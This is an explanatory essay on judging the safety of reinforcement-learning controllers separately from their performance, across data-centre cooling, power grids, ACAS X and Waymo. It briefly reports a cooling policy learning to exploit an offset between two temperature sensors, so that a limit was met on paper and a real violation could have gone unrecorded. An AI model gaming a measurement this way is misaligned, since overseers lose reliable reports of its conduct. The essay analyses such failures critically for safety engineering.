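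But these violations are common. The grid log contains hundreds of falls, and a car has some distance from the lane centre at every step. If a violation is rarer, with a true rate of 0.2%, and the critic overestimates by 0.5 percentage points in ordinary states, the regression error looks negligible, but the estimated rate is 0.7%, more than three times the true rate. An underestimate of the same size can make the estimate miss the violations completely.

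Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that real logs usually lack the exploration that Le and colleagues assume. Their own method treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous. They acknowledge that this distorts the critic, so a team could not use the critic's output as an estimate of the violation rate. Jang and colleagues similarly complain that the outputs of learned safety critics in general often don't match the actual probability of a violation.

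The algorithm from Le et al. returns a mixture of policies, and they suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick the one the critics rate best. As with the 20 candidates, this favours policies whose violations the critics underestimate.

Data logged under the old controller are useful for discarding bad candidates and choosing one to test. They can justify releasing a new policy only if the old controller varied its actions at random, the new policy's actions stay close to those in the log, and the log contains enough violations to estimate their rate.

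### Collecting new data safely

If the log is inadequate, the team has to run a new test on the plant, which is slow as well as risky. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) note in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* that each step in Google's data-centre cooling system takes five minutes, so a test of a million steps would take more than nine years.

One method uses a separate policy to collect data. This policy chooses actions that make the estimate as precise as possible, while keeping its expected violation cost within (1 + ε) times that of the policy under evaluation. The estimate is provably correct on average and at least as precise as one from running the evaluated policy itself. When ε is zero, collecting data also has no higher expected violation cost than running the evaluated policy.

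That is a weak assurance if the policy itself may be dangerous. They chose a relative limit because an absolute one may be impossible to meet.

The method also estimates reward, and it may skip actions that earn no reward even if they cause violations. A team could replace reward with violation cost, but then estimating violations precisely conflicts with limiting them. For a single decision that either causes a violation or doesn't, the method can estimate the violation rate more precisely than running the policy only if it chooses the violating actions more often. The constraint forbids this when ε is zero, so the method is then no more precise than running the policy.

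In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) instead measure safety against a default policy the operator already trusts. Their algorithm keeps a running safety budget, based on cautious estimates of how its data collection compares with the default. It can run more informative policies while the budget is positive, and it returns to the default when the budget is negative. At the cooling plant, the team would try the new behaviour on some days and return to the old controller whenever the tests had used up the safety budget.

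The theory assumes a small, finite set of states and known rules for how the system moves between them. Mukherjee and his co-authors also prove that in some problems no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even when the amount of noise in the rewards and costs is known. An operator may therefore have to choose between accepting some extra risk during testing and never finding out whether the new policy is safe.

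### What a strict gate costs

The most obvious drawback of a strict gate is that it rejects good policies. At the cooling plant, 45% of policies with a true violation rate of 0.2% fail the 299-day test, and the operator loses the savings. More testing is the best remedy where a simulator can easily run more days. A 628-day test that allows two violations reduces the share of these policies that fail from 45% to 13%. On a real plant, no practical test is long enough for very small limits. Testing against a limit of one violation day in 10,000 would take about 82 years without a violation.

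A policy's chance of passing the gate changes smoothly with its true violation rate, although one bad day out of 299 turns a pass into a failure, even if the building was too hot for only six minutes. A policy with a true rate of 0.9% has a 7% chance of passing the 299-day test, and one at 1.1% has a 4% chance, so the test barely distinguishes them. The gate can seem arbitrary near the limit because differences in results there are mostly luck, which a longer test reduces. If six minutes of heat shouldn't count as a violation, the operator should change the definition before the next test.

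Sometimes no policy passes. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the Seldonian paper, proposes going back to the existing solution in that case, and notes that the approach works best where there is one. It also notes that an algorithm that always refuses to return a policy satisfies the definition. Because a developer could therefore claim a perfect safety record for a useless product, developers also need to report the share of attempts that produce a policy.

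Keeping the old controller isn't always safer, however. Suppose it overheats the building on 4% of days, and the new policy has just completed 90 days without a violation, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% on its violation rate. The new policy fails the 1% gate, but keeping the old controller would very probably overheat the building more often.

Staged release is a good answer to this. The team can run the new policy in one building, with the old controller ready to take over, and continue counting days towards the 299. Running it in ten buildings for a month would be quicker, but the buildings share the same weather, so 300 building-days are not 300 independent trials. If the old controller takes over whenever the temperature approaches the ceiling, the result applies to the two controllers together, not to the new policy alone.

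Prinster and his co-authors stage deployment more gradually, by mixing a trusted policy with a new one and capping how much more likely any action can become. At a cap of 2, no action is more than twice as likely as before, so the violation rate for a single decision can at most double. The method uses data from the trusted policy to find the highest cap such that, after a cautious adjustment, that cap and every lower one meet the operator's risk tolerance. It starts from the lowest cap to avoid choosing a higher one whose estimated risk is low only by chance.

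In tests on choosing experiments and designing biological molecules, moderate caution sometimes improved results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. However, the guarantee covers average risk, so over many uses some released policies may exceed the tolerance if others stay below it. The Seldonian guarantee limits how often that happens. The simple argument about doubling also fails for a controller that makes 240 decisions a day, because the caps multiply across decisions.

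The operator can also raise the limit. Le and his co-authors write that if a constraint is infeasible, "we can simply increase the constraint" by a tiny amount. This is harmless in a proof, but at a plant it means accepting more overheating, so whoever is responsible for the building should make that decision explicitly and record the reason.

If the team has tested only one policy, it can raise the limit after the test without invalidating the statistics. The bound after 90 clean days is 3.3% whether the limit is 1% or 4%. The operator only has to decide whether a 3.3% violation rate would be acceptable, ideally as if they did not yet know how much money the policy saves.

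## Does a safeguard on each action make the separate judgement unnecessary?

The team still has to judge violations separately, even though a safeguard can prevent nearly all of them. A gate tests a whole policy before release, while a safeguard checks each action as the system runs and blocks or changes any that would break a constraint. For example, if the cooling policy tries to switch off a chiller on a hot afternoon, the safeguard keeps the chiller running. Separate judgement is still necessary because the team releases the policy and the safeguard together, and the safeguard can fail too.

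### Making the smallest correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a "safety layer" for systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures must never exceed their thresholds. The layer changes an unsafe action as little as possible. To do this, it predicts the effect of each action on the temperature T:

next temperature ≈ T + g(s)·a.

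Here a is the action, such as the change in each machine's power, and g(s) is how sensitive the temperature is to each part of the action in state s. A small neural network, trained on records of random actions, supplies g(s). If the policy proposes the action μ and the ceiling is C, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to T + g·a ≤ C.

Because the prediction is linear in a, the solution is a short formula:

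λ = max(0, (T + g·μ − C) / (g·g)), a* = μ − λg.

The numerator is how far the proposed action would take the temperature above the ceiling. The layer recalculates λ for every action, whereas constrained training adjusts its multiplier gradually.

Suppose the building is at 24.7°C, the ceiling is 25°C, and the policy proposes cutting chiller power by 10% and fan speed by 5%. Each 1% cut in chiller power warms the building by 0.04°C and each 1% cut in fan speed warms it by 0.02°C, so it would reach 25.2°C, which is 0.2°C over the ceiling. Since g·g is 0.002 and λ is 0.2/0.002 = 100, the layer reduces the cuts to 6% and 3%, and the building warms to exactly 25°C.

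The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time. If heat and humidity are both near their upper limits, correcting one may push the other over its limit, and the layer then needs a slower calculation that handles both.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded area. They trained ten policies per task, and none broke a constraint. They also tried penalising the policy for going near the boundary, with six different widths for the penalty zone, but a significant share of runs ended in a violation at every width.

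When the training records held one random action fixed for a whole run, the safety layer's prediction model became more accurate, but the layer protected the system less well. A team therefore can't judge a safeguard by its prediction error and has to test it in operation.

The layer also checks only one step ahead. A spaceship at full speed may be too close to a wall to stop by the time the layer predicts a collision, so Dalal and colleagues made the layer intervene slightly before the real boundary. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) point out that this margin was an experimental fix for inertia, with no theory to support it. They also object that such layers need a precise model of the system, which is rarely available in reinforcement learning.

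### Checking that a safe future exists

A stricter safeguard allows an action only if the system can stay safe indefinitely afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that relies on a set of safe states computed in advance. From any state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it despite any disturbance within a stated bound. If the policy chooses an action that might take the system out of the set, the safeguard substitutes the nearest action that can't. At the cooling plant, it could stop the policy from draining the chilled-water store in the morning, hours before the building would overheat.

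Other safeguards hand control to a backup policy. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (Zhang, Wu and Boulet, 2023) uses a learned estimate of risk to decide when to switch. This method needs no exact model, but it keeps the system safe only with high probability.

### Choosing among controllers already proved safe

A designer can also restrict the policy's choices. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) give a drone's policy a list of controllers that should each keep the drone within a safe set of states. The policy only chooses which controller to use at each moment, so in principle even a bad policy is safe.

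They tested four ways of choosing, with 40 simulated ten-second flights each:

| How the policy chooses | Average reward | Controller switches per flight | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| At random 10% of the time | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| At random 30% of the time | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Always at random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

No flight broke a constraint. Performance varied widely while the pitch angle barely changed, as intended. But 40 flights without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 7%, so any stronger assurance has to come from the proof.

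The proof doesn't cover switching between controllers, because it derives a separate safe set for each one. A drone inside one controller's set may be outside the next one's, and switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. The random policy's flights are reassuring because they switched controllers constantly, but they don't prove that one set works for every controller.

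### What a safeguard hides

With a working safeguard, a policy that often chooses unsafe actions and one that rarely does can both have a violation rate of zero. In one comparison in *FAITH* (2026), which develops learned safeguards for complex systems, only about 22% of runs without a safeguard were safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained with a safeguard may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it, but adds that this doesn't matter if the safeguard is always present.

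The safeguard also removes information that the learning algorithm could use. Suppose the policy can safely cut chiller power by at most 6% at a given moment. If it proposes 7%, 20% or 100%, the safeguard reduces the cut to 6% each time, and the building's temperature and the money saved are the same, so the algorithm cannot learn that 7% was nearly right and 100% was far too large.

Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They prove that a perfect critic would give all such proposals the same value, so those values could not guide the policy back towards the safe actions. In one of their illustrations, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal, and the corrected action was not the best safe one.

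The severity of the problem depends on how training handles the safeguard. An algorithm can treat the safeguard as part of the plant and learn its effects from experience. Errors in the learned critic may then help, because they can leave some slope where a perfect critic would be flat. The algorithm can instead treat the safeguard as the last step of the policy and calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposed one, but this change is exactly zero in the direction of the correction.

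In principle, the two approaches can perform equally well. They produce identical policies with one common type of algorithm, which chooses actions partly at random and uses a critic that rates only states. In the experiments with policies without randomness, treating the safeguard as part of the plant often worked better, and several training runs with the other approach failed to converge.

### Penalising interventions

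The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the safeguard intervenes, equal to

w × (distance between proposed and corrected action)².

A 100% cut then carries a much larger penalty than a 7% cut. Markgraf and colleagues tested four values of w, from 0.1 to 2, on four tasks. The table gives some of their results with the safeguard treated as part of the plant. TD3 trains policies without randomness, while A2C trains policies that choose actions partly at random.

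| Task, algorithm and w | Interventions per run, without → with penalty | Return, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a drone, TD3, w = 2 | 194 → 46 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Running a building's heat pump and battery, A2C, w = 2 | 17 → 2 | −14.1 → −13.4 |
| The same building, TD3, w = 1 | 17 → 0 | −16.1 → −23.1 |
| Steering around obstacles, A2C, w = 2 | 57 → 100 | −19.5 → −56.1 |

On the drone, the penalty reduced interventions and improved the return. In the building, it eliminated interventions with TD3 but made the return much worse. On the obstacle course, it led to more interventions and a far lower return. An obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal there, so the best route ran close to the limit of what was safe. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety, and to how well A2C already did without a penalty.

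They also propose a penalty critic for training that treats the safeguard as part of the policy. The critic learns to predict future intervention penalties separately from reward. In the building, TD3 with this critic and w at 0.5 achieved a return of −12.7, better than either TD3 result in the table, but the safeguard still intervened 15 times per run. Training with the safeguard as part of the policy also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

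A penalty on interventions has the same weakness as a penalty on violations, because nobody knows the right weight before training. The penalty can still help during training, but the team should count interventions separately when it judges the finished policy.

### How far can an operator rely on the guarantee?

A valid safeguard can establish that the cooling plant meets a limit too strict for any practical test to confirm, such as one violation day in 10,000. A proof can cover every state in the safe set before the plant starts. The safeguard can also protect the plant during training, when the policy is at its worst.

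*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained only for performance behind a safeguard can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the constraints itself. If so, a team could build the safeguard once and train the policy for savings alone.

But the guarantee holds only if the model is right. The building model in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments treats outdoor temperature as a disturbance within fixed bounds, so the guarantee would not hold on a day hotter than the upper bound. It might also not hold after a compressor failure that the model doesn't include.

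The safeguard also needs correct measurements. A badly placed thermometer can give wrong readings to the safeguard as easily as to a gate, and if both use the same thermometer, neither will reveal the error.

Finally, a safeguard can choose a safe action only if one exists, and none does once a violation has become unavoidable. For such states, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers only how many steps the best policy could delay the failure. Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that a safe action is available, and Markgraf and colleagues consider only states that have one. A team needs a separate plan for what the plant should do when no safe action exists.

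A safeguard can also fail by blocking safe actions. The *Dyna-Style* paper warns that this is especially harmful where the policy could earn the most reward. At the cooling plant, a safeguard that never lets the temperature exceed the ceiling may also be stricter than the operator wants, since the limit allows an average of six minutes a day above it.

### Independent shutdown systems

Chemical plants and refineries separated control from protection long before anyone trained a control policy. A controller keeps the process running, and a separate system shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) adopts unchanged the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these shutdown systems.

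Unless the ordinary controller meets the same standard, it must be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the shutdown system. The two may share a sensor or valve only in limited circumstances. Before sharing a sensor whose failure would upset the controller and create a need for shutdown, the plant must show that the overall risk is acceptable. The standard requires this because the failure that caused the emergency could also disable the shutdown system.

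The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives a more practical reason for separation. Plants change their controllers far more often than their shutdown systems, and separation makes those changes easier. It would do the same for a learned policy that a team retrains every month. The association accepts that combining control and shutdown in one processor sometimes has advantages, but says this may require significant extra technical and organisational measures.

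The standard also limits how much protection a plant can credit to the ordinary controller. Under the 2003 edition, a plant may claim that a controller that doesn't meet the standard reduces a risk by a factor of less than 10. In a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, Ed Marszal reads the newer text as also allowing a factor of exactly 10. He is a member of the American committee that works on the standard. He gives the example of a furnace controller that turns the flame down when the flow of liquid through the furnace drops. This often avoids a costly full shutdown, and the plant can count it as protection. But if the controller's failure caused the low flow, he says, the plant probably shouldn't count the controller as protection.

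A safety layer that uses the same computer and thermometer as the policy seems much closer to this furnace control than to an independent shutdown system. It is worth having, but proving its formula correct doesn't make it independent.

The standard also requires plants to track how often the shutdown system has to act and why, and to compare that rate with the rate assumed in the design. It recommends reviewing any change to the ordinary controller that could alter this rate, such as replacing an old cooling controller with a learned policy.

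Suppose the cooling plant's shutdown system fails on one demand in 100, independently each time. Protection fails about once a century if the old controller needs the system once a year, but about once every two years if the new policy needs the same system once a week. A 90-day test of the new policy would probably not reveal the difference, since there is an 88% chance that no failure would occur during the test.

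### What to estimate when there is a safeguard

The team should first estimate violations with the safeguard on, using the same constraints and confidence bounds as for any other policy. These are the violations the building will have in operation, including those the safeguard fails to prevent. The team should measure temperature with instruments the safeguard doesn't use.

The separate judgement should also include an estimate of how often the safeguard intervenes, and by how much. Interventions are usually more common than violations, so a short test can estimate their rate more precisely. If the safeguard intervenes 13 times in 90 days, and the interventions are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21 per 90 days. The operator can set a limit on this rate too. If the safeguard fails on 1% of demands and the operator will accept one failure in 50 years, the limit is two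 demands a year.

The last estimate is of violations with the safeguard off, and the team should make it only in a simulator. A high figure is not enough to reject the policy, because the plant will normally run with the safeguard on. But the estimate shows what would happen if the safeguard failed and stayed off for a day. It can also reveal that the safeguard misses danger. If the policy overheats the simulated building for three hours a day with the safeguard off, and almost as long with it on, a low intervention count suggests that the safeguard isn't working.

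## How do operators and regulators separate safety from performance in practice?

Operators and regulators usually measure safety separately from performance, but they don't always turn each measurement into a strict pass-or-fail test. The strictest limits are in commercial cooling and power grids, where they apply to individual actions or to the state of the system while it runs. In aviation and automated driving, people judge a whole system before release against several safety measures, and they may accept a poor result on one if the others are good.

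| | Commercial cooling | Power grids | Aircraft collision avoidance | Automated driving (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for | Low energy use | Low cost of supply | A weighted sum of near collisions and alerts | Left open by the approval process |
| Judged separately | 59 limits on actions, 24 on sensor readings | Voltages and line loads | Near collisions and several kinds of alert | Twelve criteria, including collisions and traffic rules |
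| Who sets the limits | Building managers and the control supplier | Grid operators and regulators | Committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and unions | The company's Safety Board |
| On failure | The old controller takes over | Operators change the plan | Designers adjust the weights and test again | The company blocks or restricts the release |

### Commercial cooling

Learned policies have run real cooling plants. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested one at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and their partner was Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems.

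Every five minutes the policy chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward depended on energy use alone, with no penalty for violations. Before acting, the software could check 59 of the constraints, such as the permitted range of a setting, so the policy never broke those. The other 24 applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, which also depend on weather and demand.

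For these 24, ten neural networks forecast each reading separately from energy use. The software kept a candidate action only if

average forecast + spread of the forecasts ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ten networks. If the limit on water temperature is 45°F (about 7°C) and the average forecast is 44.5°F, the action stays in when the spread is 0.3°F and drops out when it is 0.8°F. From the remaining actions, the policy usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

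This is the gated decision rule, applied to about 100,000 candidate actions instead of a handful of policies. Luo and colleagues chose it partly because they found it very hard to get anyone to give specific penalty values, a difficulty Ray, Achiam and Amodei had described in 2019.

The filter is only as reliable as the forecasts. All ten networks learned from the same data, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. They also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Switching off a chiller has effects for much longer, because the plant could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours. Hand-written rules therefore set the number of chillers running.

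Building managers and Trane set the limits. The managers had never needed to state their constraints so precisely, and some combinations of limits left the policy with no permitted action. The team relaxed several limits, in some cases because the old rule-based controller was taking actions forbidden to the new policy. That is a fair reason to change a limit, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the policy did not operate under the same limits throughout.

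If no action passed the filter, or if the policy broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, the old controller took over automatically. Either partner could also switch the policy off by hand.

The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found that the policy used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. They report constraint violations much less precisely. A chart for one site shows how well the policy kept to each limit on sensor readings, and they describe its record as comparable to that of the old controller, which also broke some limits, but they give no overall violation rate. The new policy ran for about 45 days at each site, so even if it had no violations, the trial would only show, with 95% confidence, that it violates a constraint on fewer than about 6%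 of days.

The networks were also retrained every day, so the trial tested a succession of slightly different policies. The main test for releasing a new model was whether its forecasts responded sensibly to changes in the settings. For example, it should predict that running two chillers when one is enough wastes energy. This check was useful because early versions' forecasts didn't respond to the settings at all. But it didn't measure violations, and new models didn't have to meet a limit on the violation rate before release, so the plant relied on the filter and the old controller for safety.

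Detecting violations depends on accurate sensors. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor on the shared supply pipe, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor to exactly 45°F and saved energy. If the shared sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm and no violation would have been recorded.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses these trials as its example of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It excludes Google's data-centre cooling because it would first require a public primary source showing that the controller uses reinforcement learning. That requirement may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's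 data centres.

### Power grids

A grid controller sets, for example, how much each generator produces or when batteries charge. Performance is usually the cost of supply. Violations are voltages outside their permitted range and lines carrying more power than they are rated for.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says that conventional reinforcement learning commonly uses hand-designed penalties for unsafe actions, while the methods it reviews mostly rely on more active mechanisms. It covers uses from real-time operation to long-term planning, including some real installations, and lists large networks and robustness under uncertainty as critical challenges.

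Grid operators used a pass-fail safety test long before anyone trained a control policy. The test, called the N-1 rule, requires a grid to stay within its limits even after losing any single line, transformer or generator. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 70 megawatts each. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other must carry all 140, so the plan fails the test. The operator has to cut the total flow to 100 megawatts, even if that means using a more expensive generator closer to the customers.

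A team that counted only actual overloads would record a violation cost of zero for the plan with 140 megawatts, and might see nothing wrong for years. The N-1 rule exposes the danger because it applies to the state of the grid, whether or not a line fails. Line ratings depend on the equipment, and grid operators and regulators set the permitted voltages, so the people who train a policy can't choose either.

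An N-1 check resembles a safeguard more than a release test, because operators repeat it as conditions change. They could apply the same check to a learned policy's plans. As with any other safeguard, they would want to know how often it rejected those plans.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Designers can use penalties to build a system that regulators then judge on separate measures. A good example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It was designed to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s.

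TCAS follows hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer has optimised in advance. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the optimisation assigns a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction. In the simplest case, an alert is worthwhile if

(reduction in the chance of a collision) × (cost of a collision) > cost of an alert.

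If the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert, the system alerts when doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the alert penalty raises that threshold to two points, which reduces nuisance alerts but increases the risk of collision.

Nobody approves the system on this penalised score. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision when aircraft use the system divided by the probability when they don't. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Separate measures count unnecessary alerts, disruptive alerts, reversals and advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

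*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of adjusting the penalties in an early version of ACAS X, which had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. All nine versions tried were much safer than TCAS, but the first issued nearly five times as many reversals. In one simulated encounter, it changed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The first three versions also issued fewer alerts in total but more of the disruptive kind, which a total count would have hidden.

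The designers responded by changing the costs. They made a first reversal more expensive and gave any further reversal an infinite cost, which turns the penalty into a constraint. They then measured everything again. The ninth version compared with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | Result for ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS |
| Near collisions caused by the system itself (part of the risk ratio) | 0.81%, against 1.62% |
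| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer (the article gives both figures) |
| Disruptive alerts | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | About two thirds fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | 6% more |

Of 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 would remain with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. The second row matters because a system can prevent many near collisions and still cause new ones. Holland and colleagues examined the new ones separately because they could go unnoticed in the overall ratio.

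The last row breaks the rule. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advice that seems safe, so it sometimes has to strengthen that advice later. The explanation is sensible, and the version was only going to a flight test, but they did not strictly require every measure to meet the rule.

European evaluators later made a similar judgement about a more mature version of ACAS X. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares it with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used acceptability criteria from 2015 as a guide, with separate measures for safety and for disruption to normal operations. ACAS X was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed the advice, and about 47% safer when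 one pilot ignored it. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre.

It did worse than TCAS on some measures. TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL argued that this difference was small compared with the overall benefit, and that better results when a pilot ignores the advice offset it. Only 85% of very close encounters triggered an instruction, compared with 97% under TCAS. The encounters that triggered none involved aircraft that converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system for European operations and monitoring it in service.

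The two exceptions differ in kind. The share of close encounters that trigger an instruction is only a proxy for safety, so it makes sense to rely on the simulated near collisions instead. The other exception is a real safety trade-off, because it accepts more risk at some altitudes in return for less risk elsewhere. That may well be the right choice, since both systems are very effective at those altitudes. A strict gate for each altitude band would have rejected ACAS X and kept a system that is more dangerous overall.

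Standards committees in the United States and Europe agree on the required performance. According to Katz and colleagues, these committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Other groups often evaluate the system independently, and aviation authorities then certify the equipment that manufacturers build.

Most of the safety evidence comes from simulation because real collisions are so rare. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take almost two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of all the world's jet traffic. Flight tests mainly check that the simulations are realistic and that pilots find the alerts acceptable. Two test campaigns included 279 scripted encounters, and nine months of ordinary flying with ACAS X led to further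 changes.

### Automated driving

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also uses several separate measures but combines them by judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria the company applies before releasing a new version of its driving system. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that this is the first time any autonomous vehicle developer has shared so much detail about its safety processes.

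The criteria don't depend on how the system learned to drive, so they would apply equally to a car trained on one of the flawed reward functions that Knox and his co-authors found. Several measure how the system drives:

- Predicted collisions per million miles, broken down by severity, against a benchmark from human drivers.
- Success at avoiding collisions that other road users would cause, against a chosen reference, such as a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the road.
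- Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
- Compliance with traffic rules, with target rates for the most important ones.

Others cover cybersecurity, unresolved software faults and whether engineers have finished the required safety analyses.

A car can satisfy simple collision limits by not moving. One of Waymo's criteria addresses this weakness by setting target rates for improper stops, slow driving and strandings, partly because a car that stops on a fast road can cause a crash.

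Within Waymo's collision avoidance criteria, good results in some scenarios can still offset bad results in others. Waymo scores scenarios in groups, adding to a group's score when the system beats the benchmark and subtracting when it does worse. If the system does better in 30 scenarios and worse in 20, the group can get a positive score even if all 20 involve a cyclist at night. Minimum scores for each group limit this problem, and the separate reviews of severe crashes and of vulnerable road users may catch what remains.

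Before each evaluation, Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets. The specialists responsible for each method then report their results, a steering committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and the board decides. According to Favarò and colleagues, no criterion takes priority over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom determines the decision. But a single event can block a release or lead to restrictions on cars already on the road, and both have happened.

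They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the board has to weigh them. This is a good argument against a single safety score, but it doesn't justify letting a release miss one of its targets, since a company can require twelve separate passes without adding anything up. A better defence is that some criteria are new or rest on poor data, and a strict pass requirement based on an unreliable measure would block good releases and could pass bad ones. Waymo first introduces new criteria for information only, then adds them to the formal review once they have matured.

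The board also decides how to release the system, and can limit the locations, conditions or total mileage. Suppose a new version might cause as many as two serious crashes per million miles. A cap of 50,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.1. Such a cap is a reasonable way to collect evidence, but it doesn't make any one journey safer, and the risk to a cyclist who meets one of the cars doesn't depend on the size of the fleet.

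Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets but point to other publications on how Waymo sets some of them. They want regulators and the industry to agree first on what to measure, then on minimum benchmarks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also has a say over where Waymo's cars drive. It approved the current operating area and conditions on 21 November 2025, according to a letter from Waymo to the state's utilities regulator.

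### Official guidance for industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners, including agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as dams, factories and building systems. The guidance covers machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning.

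Much of the advice from CISA and its partners fits the practice of judging safety separately from performance. They advise operators to test an AI system away from live equipment before using it in production, define safe operating bounds, log what the system does, and set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system, a fallback the cooling trials already had. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

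But the guidance gives no numerical safety limits. It doesn't suggest how often a policy may break a constraint, how long a test should last or how confident the operator should be in the result. It mentions performance and safety thresholds together, without requiring a system to meet each separately. An operator who combined safety and performance into a single score could plausibly claim to be following the guidance.

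The only figures appear in a fictional example about predicting generator failures, in which the operator wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The safety and security requirements cap network traffic at 80% of capacity, but they require only that false alarms be "rare" and set no limit on how many failures the system may miss. Anyone using the example as a template would have precise performance targets but mostly vague safety targets.

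CISA and its partners have good reason not to publish one limit for all sectors, since a limit that suits an office building would be wrong for a dam. They note that each sector has its own safety procedures, and that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. They could still have asked every operator, regardless of sector, to write down a limit for each constraint before testing and to report the measured violation rate with its uncertainty.

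### Who sets the limits, and who can check them?

In cooling and aviation, and for collisions in automated driving, operators and regulators largely judge a new system against the one it replaces. They then don't have to agree on an absolute number, and the comparison works well when the existing system is good. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carry it and the pilots comply, so matching it is a demanding standard. The old cooling controller broke some of its own limits, so matching its record is less reassuring. Waymo partly avoids this problem by using an always-attentive driver as a benchmark, a higher standard than the average human.

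The cases also differ in when people set the limits. EUROCONTROL's criteria were seven years old when it published its results, and Waymo approves its targets before each evaluation. Luo and colleagues changed limits during the trial, which is understandable in a first trial but would be poor practice in later ones.

The strictest pass-or-fail rules are the N-1 rule and the 59 limits on the cooling policy's actions, both of which a computer can check before anything happens. Limits on what happens afterwards are harder to enforce and require judgement, which is easier to trust when outsiders can repeat the analysis. Aviation comes closest to allowing this because its standards include the system's code and because many of the American models that generate test encounters are public. Outsiders can read Waymo's criteria but can't tell from them how close a release came to failing.

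Readers can compare the energy savings of the two buildings in the cooling trials, but not their safety. A table listing the limit for each of the 24 sensor readings and the hours each controller spent outside it would have fixed most of this.
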